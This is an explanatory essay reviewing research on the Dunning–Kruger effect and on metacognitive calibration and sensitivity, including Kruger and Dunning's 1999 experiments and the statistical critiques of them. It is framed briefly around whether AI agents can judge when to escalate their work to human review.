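# The Dunning–Kruger effect and human judgement of one's own competence, as evidence on whether AI agents can decide when to seek review

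## What it means to judge one's own competence

Self-assessment is a person's judgement of their own knowledge, skill or performance. It matters most when it determines whether anyone else will review the work. For example, a junior doctor on a night shift may think she knows why a patient's blood pressure has dropped, and must choose between treating him herself and waking a senior colleague. The colleague would check her reasoning. If she doesn't call, the treatment rests on her own unchecked belief that she understands the case.

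Written rules can't cover every situation in which a junior doctor should call for help. *Asking for senior intervention*, a Newcastle University thesis on how junior doctors judge risk, concluded that no prescribed action could have covered the many combinations of circumstances these doctors met. So they have to judge for themselves, which requires both seeing that help might be necessary and being willing to ask for it. Willingness is a real problem. In *An act of performance*, residents (doctors in specialist training) said they treated safe patient care as non-negotiable, but when deciding whether to seek help they also thought about showing that they could work independently, keeping their credibility and being accepted by the team. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a synthesis of earlier research, lists worries about losing trust, autonomy and reputation. However,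 *The national training survey 2026* by the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, found that 79% of trainees never felt apprehensive or hesitant about escalating a patient to the supervising clinician. That figure would also include doctors who didn't hesitate because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

An AI agent, a software system that carries out multi-step tasks with some autonomy, can be in the doctor's position. Its operator may let it act alone and rely on self-escalation, the agent's own decision to refer a matter to a person before acting. This safeguard works only as well as the agent estimates its own reliability, and nobody has checked that estimate when the agent decides whether to escalate.

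The best-known claim about how people judge their own competence, the Dunning–Kruger effect, is that the least skilled overrate themselves most because they lack the knowledge to see their own errors. Critics reply that much of the pattern is a statistical artifact. The dispute is hard to follow without separating the several abilities that "judging one's own competence" covers, since a person can be good at one and very bad at another.

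### Totals, single answers and ranks

A doctor can ask herself how good a physician she is, how much she knows about hypertension, or whether her answer to a particular question about it is right. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* proposes comparing doctors' accuracy at each of these levels, and there is reason to expect a difference. The article cites laboratory studies by Eva and Regehr in which college students predicted their performance on specific questions much more accurately than their overall performance.

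A global self-estimate is a single judgement of one's overall score or rank on a task. Item-level confidence is a judgement of how likely one particular answer or decision is to be right. A doctor's decision to wake a senior colleague depends mainly on item-level confidence, because a doctor who is excellent overall, and knows it, may still be wrong about a particular patient.

Global self-estimates also come in two forms, estimates of score and estimates of rank. A student needs some sense of how she did to estimate her score. Six out of ten may be the best result in the class on a hard quiz and the worst on an easy one, so to estimate her rank she also needs to know how everyone else did. She usually knows much less about that.

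Researchers usually express rank as a percentile, the percentage of the group that scored lower, so the 50th percentile is the middle. To compare weak performers with strong ones, they often sort everyone by score and split the list into four equal groups, or quartiles. In a class of 40, the bottom quartile is the ten lowest scorers. Barring ties, their percentiles run from 0 to 22.5 and average a little over 11. If those ten students guess, on average, that they are at the 60th percentile, they have overrated their rank by almost 49 points, though they may have guessed their scores quite well.

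### Three meanings of overconfidence

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy reviewed the psychological literature and found that researchers used the word "overconfidence" for three different things. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student who got three questions out of ten right believes he got five. Overplacement is an exaggerated view of one's standing relative to others, as when a student guesses that she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's belief is accurate. For example, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the true length falls inside it less than half the time.

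Most people can correctly believe they are above average, so that belief alone does not show overplacement. If nine people score 8 and one scores 2, the average is 7.4 and nine out of ten beat it. But as Moore and Healy point out, a majority cannot score above the median, the middle value.

Researchers had often treated the three as signs of one underlying trait. Moore and Healy tested this on 82 people at Carnegie Mellon University, who each took 18 ten-question trivia quizzes, of which six were easy, six medium and six hard. After each quiz, before seeing the answers, they estimated their scores. On the hard quizzes they got 0.71 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.50. On the easy ones they got 8.86 and thought they had got 8.64. So the same people overestimated or underestimated themselves depending on how hard the quiz was.

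Judgements of rank show the opposite pattern. People tend to believe they are worse than others at difficult tasks and better than others at easy ones. In an extreme case, an experiment by Windschitl, Kruger and Simms, participants on average gave themselves only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native vegetation of the Amazon. One of the two students must win unless they tie, so the average should be near 50%.

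Moore and Healy explain these patterns without appealing to vanity. Suppose a student expects to get five questions right on a quiz but finishes with a rough feeling that she got one. Since the feeling is unreliable, she sensibly settles on an estimate between the two, say two and a half. If she really got one, she has overestimated herself. She has even less information about the other students, so her guess for them stays closer to five, and she concludes that she did worse than they did. On an unexpectedly easy quiz, the same reasoning leads her to underestimate her score and overestimate her rank. Moore and Healy acknowledge that their explanation does not cover overprecision.

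When people judge a single answer, two kinds of overconfidence coincide, because being too sure of the answer means overrating both one's performance and the precision of one's knowledge. This is also true of the doctor who is too sure of her diagnosis. In about three quarters of the studies of overestimation, people judged single answers. They answered questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, then stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they had chosen correctly.

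### Calibration, sensitivity and bias

Psychologists call the knowledge people have of their own thinking metacognition, and they measure it mostly by comparing item-level confidence with results.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, describe a weather forecaster whose average forecast, say a 60% chance of rain, matches the share of days on which it rains. A stricter check takes each level of confidence separately. For example, 80% of the answers a person is 80% sure about should be right.

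Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Someone who is overconfident overall can still have high sensitivity, as long as they are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to report high or low confidence, whether or not the answers are right. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early experimenter's remark that some observers are nearly always fairly confident while others seldom are. This tendency is partly a matter of choice. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* notes that participants are free to use the upper or lower end of a confidence scale, and therefore calls for measures of metacognitive ability that are independent of this habit. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali,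 Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "metacognitive bias" for any gap between how well people think they did and how well they did, which makes it the reverse of calibration. Someone who is 95% sure of every answer and right 95% of the time is biased in the first sense but not in the second, because she is perfectly calibrated.

A person can estimate their score exactly and be perfectly calibrated, yet be unable to tell which of their answers are wrong. For example, Anna gets six out of ten quiz questions right. When asked how many she got right, she correctly says six. When asked about each answer in turn, she always says she is 60% sure. Her calibration is perfect because 60% of those answers are right, but her sensitivity is zero because she is equally confident in her right and wrong answers. If a teacher offers to check any four answers, Anna can only pick at random, and on average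 she will pick 1.6 of her four mistakes.

Ben also gets six right. He is 90% sure of each right answer and 80% sure of each wrong one, a pattern Fleming and Lau use as an illustration. His confidence adds up to an expected score of 8.6, so he is badly overconfident. Yet if the teacher offers to check four answers, Ben hands over the four he is least sure about, and the teacher finds all his mistakes.

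If each student must instead ask for a check whenever they are less than 75% sure, Anna asks about all ten questions and Ben asks about none, so his four mistakes stand. Sensitivity determines whether a person picks the right things to have checked, and calibration determines whether a fixed threshold for asking will work. The night-shift doctor needs both, because she has no teacher to tell her how many mistakes to look for.

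A single overall self-rating cannot separate bias from a lack of sensitivity. Fleming and Lau point out that someone who rates her memory at eight out of ten and then does poorly on memory tests may be reluctant to rate herself low, which is bias, or unaware of her own failures, which is a lack of sensitivity. Kruger and Dunning's original 1999 study relied on single ratings of this sort.

Sensitivity also depends on how well a person does the task, which complicates any comparison of weak and strong performers. Someone who guesses every answer gets some right by luck and cannot tell the lucky guesses from the others. Researchers therefore also use metacognitive efficiency, which is sensitivity relative to what the person's task performance makes possible.

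### How closely self-estimates track performance

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, made the broadest attempt to measure how well people know their own abilities. They combined 22 meta-analyses, each of which pooled many studies comparing people's views of their abilities with test scores, grades or supervisors' ratings. Iowa State University (2014), announcing the result, put the number of people at more than 330,000, though some were probably counted more than once because ten of the meta-analyses shared samples.

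The average correlation was .29. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation between self-estimates and performance, and 0 would mean no linear relation. If both measures are normally distributed, a correlation of .29 means that when two people are picked at random, the one with the higher self-estimate performs better about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The last column of the table gives this percentage for each domain. The table omits two meta-analyses, with correlations of .29 and .27, that fit none of these domains.

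| Domain | Meta-analyses | Average correlation | How often the higher self-rater is the better performer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | .63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | .33 | 61% |
| Intellectual ability | 1 | .33 | 61% |
| Sports ability | 2 | .31 | 60% |
| Vocational skills | 6 | .26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | .22 | 57% |
| Memory ability | 1 | .15 | 55% |
| Nonverbal skills | 1 | .09 | 53% |

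Language is the outlier, and without it the overall average falls only to .28. Zell and Krizan attribute the difference to feedback. People who speak a foreign language get constant evidence of how well they are doing, against fairly objective standards. People using nonverbal skills, such as telling from someone's face whether he is lying, rarely find out whether they were right. This explanation of the highest and lowest correlations in the table is plausible, but each comes from a single meta-analysis.

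How closely self-ratings match performance also depends on what people are asked to rate. Across seven meta-analyses that allowed the comparison, ratings of a specific ability correlated .28 with performance and broad ratings .18. A "specific" ability here means something like skill at free throws, as opposed to general athleticism, so people are still judging an ability and not one particular throw. The correlation was .32 for simple tasks and .20 for highly complex ones, though that comparison rests on only two meta-analyses and Zell and Krizan did not test it formally. Self-ratings made after doing the task correlated .29 with performance, little better than the .27 for ratings made beforehand, which is surprising because taking a test would seem to teach people something about how good they are at it.

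The correlation between self-assessment and performance is weak partly because performance is measured imperfectly. A supervisor's rating, for example, is an imperfect measure of skill, so even a perfectly self-aware employee would not match it exactly. The average correlation was .30 when performance was measured by an objective test and .22 when it was measured by another person's opinion. In the ten meta-analyses that reported figures both with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average from .27 to .35, which is still modest. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a separate meta-analysis, reported a similar correlation of .32, with a confidence interval from .29 to .35.

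These correlations can't show whether people overrate themselves. If every student in a class overestimated her score by exactly three points, the correlation between estimate and score would be a perfect 1, and it would also be 1 if they all underestimated by three. Zell and Krizan note that a correlation shows neither the direction nor the size of the error. To find out whether weak performers overrate themselves more than strong ones do, researchers have to compare the estimates with the scores, group by group.

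## The 1999 experiments and the dual-burden explanation

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, made this comparison in four studies of Cornell undergraduates. They expected students in general to be too optimistic about themselves, but their main prediction was that the weakest quarter would be far too optimistic.

### The four tests

In the first test, Kruger and Dunning asked 65 students to rate how funny 30 jokes were on a scale from 1 to 11. They measured each student's ability to recognise what is funny by how closely the student's ratings matched those of professional comedians. Each student then guessed their percentile rank in this ability among Cornell students.

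People can reasonably disagree about whether a joke is funny, so the other three studies used questions with right answers. In one, 45 students answered 20 logical reasoning questions from a guide to the US law school admission test. In another, 84 students answered 20 grammar questions, deciding each time whether the underlined part of a sentence was correct or should be replaced with one of four rewordings.

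In the last study, 140 students solved ten card problems of a kind that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. For example, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over only the A and the 4, because the A might have an even number behind it and the 4 might have a vowel. It is useless to turn over the 7, a tempting choice, because nothing behind it could break the rule.

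After each of these three tests, the students estimated the percentile of their general ability in the subject, the percentile of their test score, and the number of questions they had got right. The table gives the average percentiles for the bottom and top quartiles.

| Test | Students | Bottom: actual | Bottom: own ability rating | Bottom: own test rating | Top: actual | Top: own ability rating | Top: own test rating |
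|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 65 | 12 | 58 | not asked | in graph only | in graph only | not asked |
| Logical reasoning | 45 | 12 | 68 | 62 | 86 | 74 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 67 | 61 | 89 | 72 | 70 |
| Card problems | 140 | 13 | 55 | 53 | 90 | 76 | 79 |

Kruger and Dunning gave the top quartile's humour figures only in a graph, but those students also rated themselves below their true rank.

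In the best-known result, which pools the four studies, students in the bottom quartile scored at the 12th percentile on average and put themselves at the 62nd. Any bottom quartile must average about the 12th percentile, so that figure is not a finding. The 62 is the average of the four ability ratings, so the result compares a rank on one short test with a rating of general ability. A student who did unusually badly on the test might still be right about her general ability. The students' ratings of their test scores are a fairer comparison, and they average 59, so the mismatch makes little difference.

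Someone can also misjudge her rank by misjudging her classmates, so it matters whether she can estimate her own score. The bottom quartile overestimated their scores too. On average, they thought they had answered 14.2 of the 20 logical reasoning questions correctly, but they had answered 9.6. In grammar, they estimated 12.9 and got 9.2. On the ten card problems, they thought they had solved 5.5 and had solved 0.3.

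A critic writing in Scientific American objected that comparing students by rank grossly exaggerates the overestimation at the bottom. On the logical reasoning test, for example, an error of 4.6 questions out of 20 became an error of 50 percentile points. But students who solved almost none of the card problems believed they had solved more than half, which is a large error on any scale.

Kruger and Dunning knew that chance would produce some overestimation among people picked for their low scores. They argued that chance alone would make the errors at the top as large as those at the bottom, but the bottom quartile's errors were nearly four times as large. However, chance combined with general optimism would also make the errors unequal. The pattern is easy to reproduce. Ehrlinger (2008), working with Kruger, Dunning and others, found it among hunters and college debaters.

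### The dual-burden argument

Kruger and Dunning argue that unskilled people carry a "dual burden" because the ignorance that causes their mistakes also keeps them from noticing those mistakes.

1. Producing a right answer takes certain knowledge.
2. Recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge.
3. So people who lack that knowledge make errors and cannot see them.

The first premise is hard to dispute for any task that depends on knowledge. Most of the weight falls on the second.

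The premise works well for grammar. Suppose a student writes "The list of names are on the desk" because he believes that a verb agrees with the nearest noun. When he rereads the sentence, he applies the same rule and finds no error. If he knew the right rule and wrote "are" in a hurry, he might well catch the mistake when rereading. So even in grammar, the premise covers errors that come from ignorance but not slips.

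Singing is different because hearing the pitch takes a good ear, while hitting it takes control of the breath and voice. A singer can have the ear without the control, so when she goes flat she may hear it as clearly as her audience does.

Kruger and Dunning conceded that such cases exist. Their examples were basketball coaches who understand the game thoroughly but can't dunk, and art appraisers who can judge fine calligraphy but know they lack the steady hand to produce it. A golfer also needs no expertise to see that he has hit his ball onto a parked car. Kruger and Dunning therefore expected the dual burden mainly in fields like grammar and logic, where being good depends mostly on knowing the rules.

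Physical work can be hard to judge without the right knowledge, and some intellectual work is easy to check without being able to do it. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a study in which student nurses dressed a wound and then watched, with an instructor, a video of themselves doing it. The students noticed 92% of the errors that the instructors saw in the use of gloves, but only 15% of those in the handling of swabs. They seem not to have known what counts as a mistake with a swab. In contrast, a student who can't solve an equation can still check a proposed answer by substituting it and seeing whether the two sides match.

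The 1999 tests could not reveal a difference between the ability to produce a good answer and the ability to recognise one, because they required students to produce very little. Students rated jokes that other people had written, chose among rewordings of a sentence and picked cards. On such a test, a student who cannot recognise the correct rewording gets the question wrong. If the students had written jokes and then judged them, the results might have shown a difference between the two abilities.

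Weak students' inability to see their errors also doesn't fully explain why they think they did well, because they might instead have no idea how they did and guess low. Kruger and Dunning's explanation was that people usually choose the answer that seems most reasonable to them, and so assume it was right unless they learn otherwise. Their opening example was McArthur Wheeler, who robbed two Pittsburgh banks in 1995 without a disguise because he thought that lemon juice on his face would make him invisible to the cameras. He was wrong, but he had no more reason to doubt his theory than people usually have to doubt what they believe.

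The dual burden should therefore produce overconfidence only in people who have some belief to go on. Most people, for example, know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. Dunning makes the same point with heart surgery: very few people would volunteer to perform a friend's triple bypass, but many football fans think they could manage their team better than its manager does.

Experience does not seem to correct the fans' or the students' views of their own ability, even though Cornell undergraduates have had years of marks for grammar and reasoning. Kruger and Dunning suggested that people seldom hear from others that their abilities are poor, and that when they fail, they can blame bad luck or too little effort. They also suspected that weak performers would learn little from watching better ones, and they tested this directly.

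### Showing students other people's answers

Four to six weeks after the grammar test, Kruger and Dunning brought back all 17 students from the bottom quartile and all 19 from the top. Without an answer key, each student graded five tests that classmates had taken. The five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole class, and the students knew this. They then looked at their own tests again and gave new estimates of their ability, rank and score.

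The experiment tested two predictions. If recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing one, weak students should be worse at grading other people's answers. And if they can't tell that a classmate's answers are better than their own, seeing those answers should not lower their self-estimates.

The weak students were worse graders. The grades they gave correlated .37 on average with the true scores, against .66 for the top quartile. They misjudged the score on each 20-question test by about 3.5 questions, while the top students were off by about 1.8. This supports the second premise for grammar, but grading a grammar test without a key is very close to taking it again, so we would expect weak students to do it badly. The correlation of .37 also means that they could partly tell good tests from bad.

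Before grading their classmates' tests, the weakest students put their own score at about the 61st percentile. Afterwards they put it at the 65th, a change small enough to be due to chance. The top students raised their estimate from the 70th to the 80th, closer to their actual 89th. A weak student could learn nothing from grading if she marks a classmate's answer wrong wherever it differs from her own.

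But the evidence for this is thin. Both groups' estimates rose, and Kruger and Dunning tested each group's change separately without reporting whether the two changes differed. They also had no control group that gave new estimates after the same number of weeks without grading any tests. The experiment shows that grading five tests did not correct the weak students' overestimation, but it can't establish that only the strong students were able to learn from comparison.

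### Teaching the low scorers logic

The experiment with the card problems was meant to be decisive. After the students had taken the test and estimated their results, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half of them a short packet that taught a method for solving such problems. The other half spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. All the students then reviewed their own answers, which they could not change, marked each one right or wrong, and estimated their results again.

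Kruger and Dunning reasoned that if low scorers overrated themselves only because their scores were low, teaching them after the test should not change their estimates, because their scores would stay the same. If they overrated themselves because they lacked the knowledge to see their errors, teaching them that knowledge should lower their estimates.

| Bottom-quartile students | Problems they thought they had solved, before | After | Answers correctly marked right or wrong, out of 10 |
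|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (19) | 5.3 | 1.0 | 9.3 |
| Untrained (18) | 5.8 | 6.3 | 3.5 |

The trained students went from thinking they had solved about half the problems to thinking they had solved one. The untrained students became slightly more confident.

Someone who marked her answers by tossing a coin would judge five of them correctly on average, so the untrained students, at 3.5, did worse than chance. Uncertainty alone can't explain that. They had most likely used the same wrong method on almost every problem and still believed in it when they checked their work. The packet replaced that method, and students could then see nearly all their errors.

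This is the best evidence in the paper for the dual-burden account. Kruger and Dunning assigned the training at random, so it must have caused the difference. The result shows that people can fail to see an error because they lack the knowledge they needed to avoid it. It is less clear how far this extends. A single idea solves all ten card problems, but a grammar test draws on many separate rules and a sense of humour may not consist of rules at all, so ten minutes of teaching would probably improve either one much less.

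The training also doesn't explain why low scorers initially overrated themselves so much more than high scorers did. Teaching students the method was almost the same as giving them an answer key, which would lead anyone to correct a mistaken estimate, whether the mistake came from an inability of the unskilled to see their own errors or from optimism that everyone shares. The top students who received the training packet also revised their estimates, raising the rank they gave their test scores from the 78th percentile to the 87th.

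Kruger and Dunning tried to close this gap with a statistical analysis. They found that students who were worse at marking their own answers overrated themselves more, even when their test scores were the same. For the weakest students, however, the two measures are nearly the same, so we would expect them to go together. A student who got all ten problems wrong but thinks six are right has overestimated her score by six and marked six answers incorrectly.

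The training did not fully correct the students' view of their rank either. They now thought they had solved only one problem in ten, yet they still put their test score at the 32nd percentile, well above its actual rank. Knowing the right answers gave them little information about how their classmates had done. They also lowered their rating of their general logical ability from the 55th percentile to the 44th. Kruger and Dunning counted this as better self-knowledge, which is a little odd given that these students had just become better at logic.

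### Why top scorers underrate themselves

The top quartile underrated their rank in every study. Kruger and Dunning attributed this separately to the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think and answer as you do. A student who finds a grammar test easy assumes that her classmates did too. She knows she did well but doesn't realise that this was unusual.

If so, top students should misjudge their rank but not their score. On the grammar test, they thought they had got 16.9 questions right, close to the actual 16.4, but they placed that score at the 70th percentile when it belonged at the 89th. Grading their classmates' tests then raised their estimate of their rank by ten percentile points and barely changed their estimate of their score. This fits the explanation well, because seeing their classmates' mistakes gave them information about how others had done.

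The logical reasoning test fits less well. The top students on that test thought they had answered 14.0 questions correctly on average, when they had answered 16.9. That difference fell just short of statistical significance in a group of 13, but it suggests that they doubted their own answers as well as overrating their classmates. Kruger and Dunning also acknowledged that chance was a likely explanation, since people selected for very high scores tend to have less extreme self-estimates.

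Kruger and Dunning concluded that the weakest students misjudge themselves, while the strongest misjudge others. This contrast is too simple, because the trained students who still ranked a score of one out of ten at the 32nd percentile were also misjudging others.

### What the popular version gets wrong

In the experiments on logic, grammar and the card problems, the bottom quartile rated both their ability and their test rank lower than the top quartile rated theirs. The experiments therefore did not find that the least competent people are the most confident, which is the popular version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. Dunning reports the same pattern among 141 students who had just taken a course exam. The bottom quartile placed themselves roughly 15 to 20 percentile points below where the top quartile placed themselves. Weak students have some idea that they are weaker, but they greatly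 underestimate how much.

The result closest to the popular version of the effect comes from the logical reasoning study. The bottom quartile thought they had got 14.2 questions right, and the top quartile thought they had got 14.0. With only 11 students in one group and 13 in the other, this is best read as a tie, even though the top quartile had actually got seven more questions right than the bottom.

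People also use the name "Dunning–Kruger effect" for any discovery that something is harder than it looked. In Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do*, a writer who had reason to hope for a decent first attempt in a studio class immediately finds that everyone else is better, and offers this as an example of the effect. But the dual-burden explanation is about people who do badly and go on thinking they did fine, and this writer had only the first of those burdens.

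By "incompetent", Kruger and Dunning meant only less competent than one's peers at a particular skill, and they treated this as a matter of degree. It is also a misreading to take the effect as a claim about stupid people, since a student could be in the bottom quartile for humour and the top quartile for grammar. The peers were other Cornell undergraduates, so a student at the 12th percentile of that group may have reasoned better than most people outside it.

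## How chance and shared optimism produce the same pattern

Weak performers can overrate themselves much more than strong performers do, even when both groups have the same insight into their own work. This happens when people's self-estimates follow their performance only loosely and are too high on average.

### A class with equal insight

Suppose that every student in a large class estimates her percentile by the same rule:

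estimate = 65 + 0.3 × (actual percentile − 50) + random error

The 65 is the average estimate. Since the average percentile in any class is 50, these students overestimate their rank by 15 points on average. The 0.3 is the slope, meaning that estimates rise by 0.3 points for each point of actual rank, so a student who ranks ten points above a classmate places herself only three points higher on average. The random error is as large for weak students as for strong ones, and it averages out to zero in a large group.

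The bottom quarter of the class averages the 12.5th percentile, 37.5 points below the middle. Their average estimate is 65 − 0.3 × 37.5, or about 54, so they overrate themselves by about 41 points. The top quarter averages 87.5 and estimates about 76, so they underrate themselves by about 11. This is the Dunning–Kruger pattern, even though both groups used the same rule.

To see where the errors come from, subtract the actual percentile from the estimate. On average:

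error = 15 − 0.7 × (actual percentile − 50)

Shared optimism accounts for 15 points of the error. The rest comes from the slope: for every point a student is from the middle, her estimate moves by only 0.3 points, and the other 0.7 becomes error.

| Quarter of the class | Actual percentile | Estimate | Error from the slope | Error from optimism | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 54 | +26 | +15 | +41 |
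| Second | 37.5 | 61 | +9 | +15 | +24 |
| Third | 62.5 | 69 | −9 | +15 | +6 |
| Top | 87.5 | 76 | −26 | +15 | −11 |

The slope alone would produce equally large errors in the bottom and top quarters. Optimism adds to the bottom quarter's overestimate and cancels more than half of the top quarter's underestimate. Students near the 71st percentile are right on average, but only because the two effects happen to cancel there.

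These numbers are realistic. In the 1999 card-problem study, the line through the bottom and top quartiles' ratings of their own test rank is self-rated percentile = 65.5 + 0.34 × (actual percentile − 50). The slopes for grammar and logical reasoning were smaller, at about 0.1.

Krueger and Mueller (2002) used this argument against the dual-burden account in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the 1999 paper.) They repeated the experiment and looked for a mediator, a trait such as metacognitive skill that would link low scores to large overestimates, but none of the candidates they tried did. They also found that the errors were no longer lopsided once they removed either the regression or the general optimism.

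The worked example behaves the same way. Without the optimism, the errors at the two ends are +26 and −26. With a slope of 1, everyone places themselves 15 points too high, except the best students, who cannot place themselves above 100. The failure to find a mediator is weaker evidence, because a study with a poor measure of metacognitive skill would also have failed to find one.

In 2006, Burson, Larrick and Klayman made the argument more exact with the noise-plus-bias account. In this account, everyone's self-estimates are imprecise and biased in the same direction, usually towards optimism, and this alone produces the pattern.

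### Hard tasks reverse the pattern

The noise-plus-bias account predicts that the strongest performers would misjudge themselves most if something made the whole group pessimistic. The dual-burden account doesn't predict this. If the average estimate in the worked example were 35 instead of 65, the bottom quarter would estimate about 24, which is only 11 points too high, while the top quarter would estimate about 46, which is 41 points too low.

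Hard tasks should have this effect, since people tend to rank themselves too low on them, as Moore and Healy found. Burson and her colleagues made quiz questions harder by requiring very precise answers. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) write that the worst performers on these questions judged themselves fairly accurately and the best greatly underestimated themselves. They argue that regression to the mean easily explains this reversal and that the dual-burden account cannot.

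The low scorers on the hard quiz had probably not gained any insight. Nearly everyone guessed that they ranked low, and the low scorers were right. Similarly, the top scorers on an easy test may look self-aware only because nearly everyone guesses high. The gap between a person's estimated and actual rank is therefore a poor measure of insight.

But the reversal does not refute the dual-burden account outright, because Kruger and Dunning expected overconfidence only where people have some belief to base their estimate on, and they may have none on a hard enough quiz. The reversal is a bigger problem for their explanation of why top scorers underrate themselves. A strong student who finds a quiz hard and assumes that her classmates are like her should think they found it hard too, so she has no reason to be pessimistic about her rank.

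### Why estimates rise more slowly than scores

The noise-plus-bias account depends mainly on the slope. Critics of the Dunning–Kruger effect give several reasons for the slope, but often fail to distinguish between them.

One cause is that self-estimates and performance are imperfectly correlated. McIntosh and Della Sala illustrate this with the height and weight of 100 people. Tall people tend to be heavier, but the 25 shortest people will not be exactly the 25 lightest. On average, the short people will therefore rank higher for weight than for height, and the tall people will rank lower. This would happen even if height and weight were measured perfectly, and it doesn't depend on any special trait of short people.

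Ackerman, Beier and Bowen showed the same thing with random numbers in 2002 (the passage is reproduced in Replication Index's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*). They generated 500 pairs of numbers with a correlation of .19, calling one number in each pair "objective knowledge" and the other "self-reported knowledge". The quarter with the least knowledge were 1.22 units below average in knowledge but only 0.21 below in self-report. The top quarter were 1.36 above average in knowledge but only 0.27 above in self-report. The errors at the two ends were about equal because the simulation included no optimism.

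An imperfect correlation is not enough to produce the pattern. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, simulated 1,000 people whose skill scores had a standard deviation of 15, roughly the typical distance from the average. They set each person's self-estimate to her real skill plus a random error with a standard deviation of 30, which made the correlation between estimate and skill only about .45. The pattern still did not appear, because overestimates and underestimates balanced out at every level of skill.

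The slope equals the correlation times the spread of the estimates, divided by the spread of the scores. In that simulation, the estimates were more spread out than the scores, by enough to keep the slope at 1. Real people's estimates tend to vary less, because someone who is unsure how she did will usually guess near the average.

A percentile scale also limits how far estimates can spread. Actual percentiles have a standard deviation of about 29, and no set of numbers between 0 and 100 can have one above 50. If the correlation is .29, the average that Zell and Krizan found, the slope of estimated against actual percentiles therefore cannot exceed about 0.5. Replication Index calls the Dunning–Kruger pattern a statistical necessity, which is true of percentile estimates that correlate this weakly with performance, but not of every imperfect self-estimate.

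### Using one noisy score twice

A test can also create the pattern by measuring skill badly. Suppose a student can usually answer seven out of ten questions, and knows it, but gets an unlucky set and answers only four. Her bad luck puts her in the bottom quarter and makes her estimate of seven look three points too high. Lucky students end up in the top quarter and look modest. McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double dipping", because researchers use the same score to sort people and to work out how wrong their estimates are.

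Greenberg and Cobeta isolated this effect by simulating people who knew their own skill perfectly. Those who scored low on a noisy test still appeared to overrate themselves, and the apparent overrating grew as the test got noisier.

Whether the student made a mistake depends on what the researcher asked. If the question was about her general ability, she was right and the test was misleading. If it was about the test she had just taken, she was wrong, because she got four. As Replication Index points out, a test score of 60% is still the actual score, even if the test measures ability badly. But her error about the test may come from luck she couldn't detect rather than a special lack of insight among weak students.

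According to Replication Index, Krueger and Mueller made two arguments in 2002, one about imperfect correlation and one about unreliable tests, and Kruger and Dunning replied only to the second. They said that unreliability could not fully explain the errors. Even if they were right, correcting for an unreliable test still leaves a slope below 1 wherever people are unsure how they did.

Dunning did address the other argument in his 2011 review, objecting that calling the pattern a regression effect relabels it without explaining why people's perceptions follow their performance so loosely. He is right that this needs an explanation, but uncertainty that affects everyone equally would explain it. The dual-burden account requires weak performers to be worse at judging themselves than strong performers are.

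### The ends of the scale

A student who scores 95 out of 100 can overestimate that score by at most 5 points but can underestimate it by up to 95. Students at the bottom of the scale have more room to guess too high than too low. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, argue that these limits explain the whole pattern.

The data come from 665 economics students in Moscow, who predicted their grade on a statistics exam after finishing the first of its two parts. Students whose predictions came within three points of their grade earned a bonus point, which gave them a reason to predict carefully. In the simplest version of the model, each prediction is the student's actual grade plus a random error, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 100 lowered to 100.

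For example, suppose students who score 5 make prediction errors with a standard deviation of 30. Many of them would guess below 0, but the scale stops there, so they guess 0 instead and the average prediction rises to about 15. Students who score 50 are equally far from both limits, so their average prediction stays at 50.

Nobody predicts 0 or 100, so Magnus and Peresetsky refined the model to let students near those limits give less extreme predictions. They report a near-perfect fit to the data and conclude that the effect "does not reflect human nature".

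The fit is less impressive than it sounds, because Magnus and Peresetsky had to assume errors with a standard deviation of 29.6 to get it. The students' real errors had a standard deviation of about 13. Magnus and Peresetsky's maximum likelihood estimate, which uses the values that make the observed data most probable, was 12.7. With errors of that size, the limits matter only near the ends of the scale, so a student who scored 70 would still predict almost exactly 70 on average.

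The version with the smaller errors matched the weak students well and the strong students less well. Magnus and Peresetsky attribute the weaker match to the small number of high grades, since only 14% of students scored above 60. They may be right, but the limits then explain only some overestimation among very weak students, not the whole pattern.

The model also does not explain optimism, because Magnus and Peresetsky first adjusted each year's predictions so that their average matched the average grade. There was little optimism to remove, since over the four years the students predicted about one point less than they got. The exception was 2017, when the average grade fell to 33 and the average prediction was 38.5. This fits Moore and Healy's explanation of why people overestimate their scores on unexpectedly hard tests.

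### Randomly generated people

Some critics have reproduced the pattern without real self-estimates. Gaze and his colleagues invented 1,154 people and gave each a random test score and a random self-rating from 1 to 100 (Gaze, 2023, *The Dunning-Kruger effect is the idea that incompetent people are the last*). When they sorted these people into quarters by score, the bottom quarter had beaten 12.5% of the others on average. Their average self-rating was about 50, like everyone else's, so they overestimated themselves by about 37.5 points.

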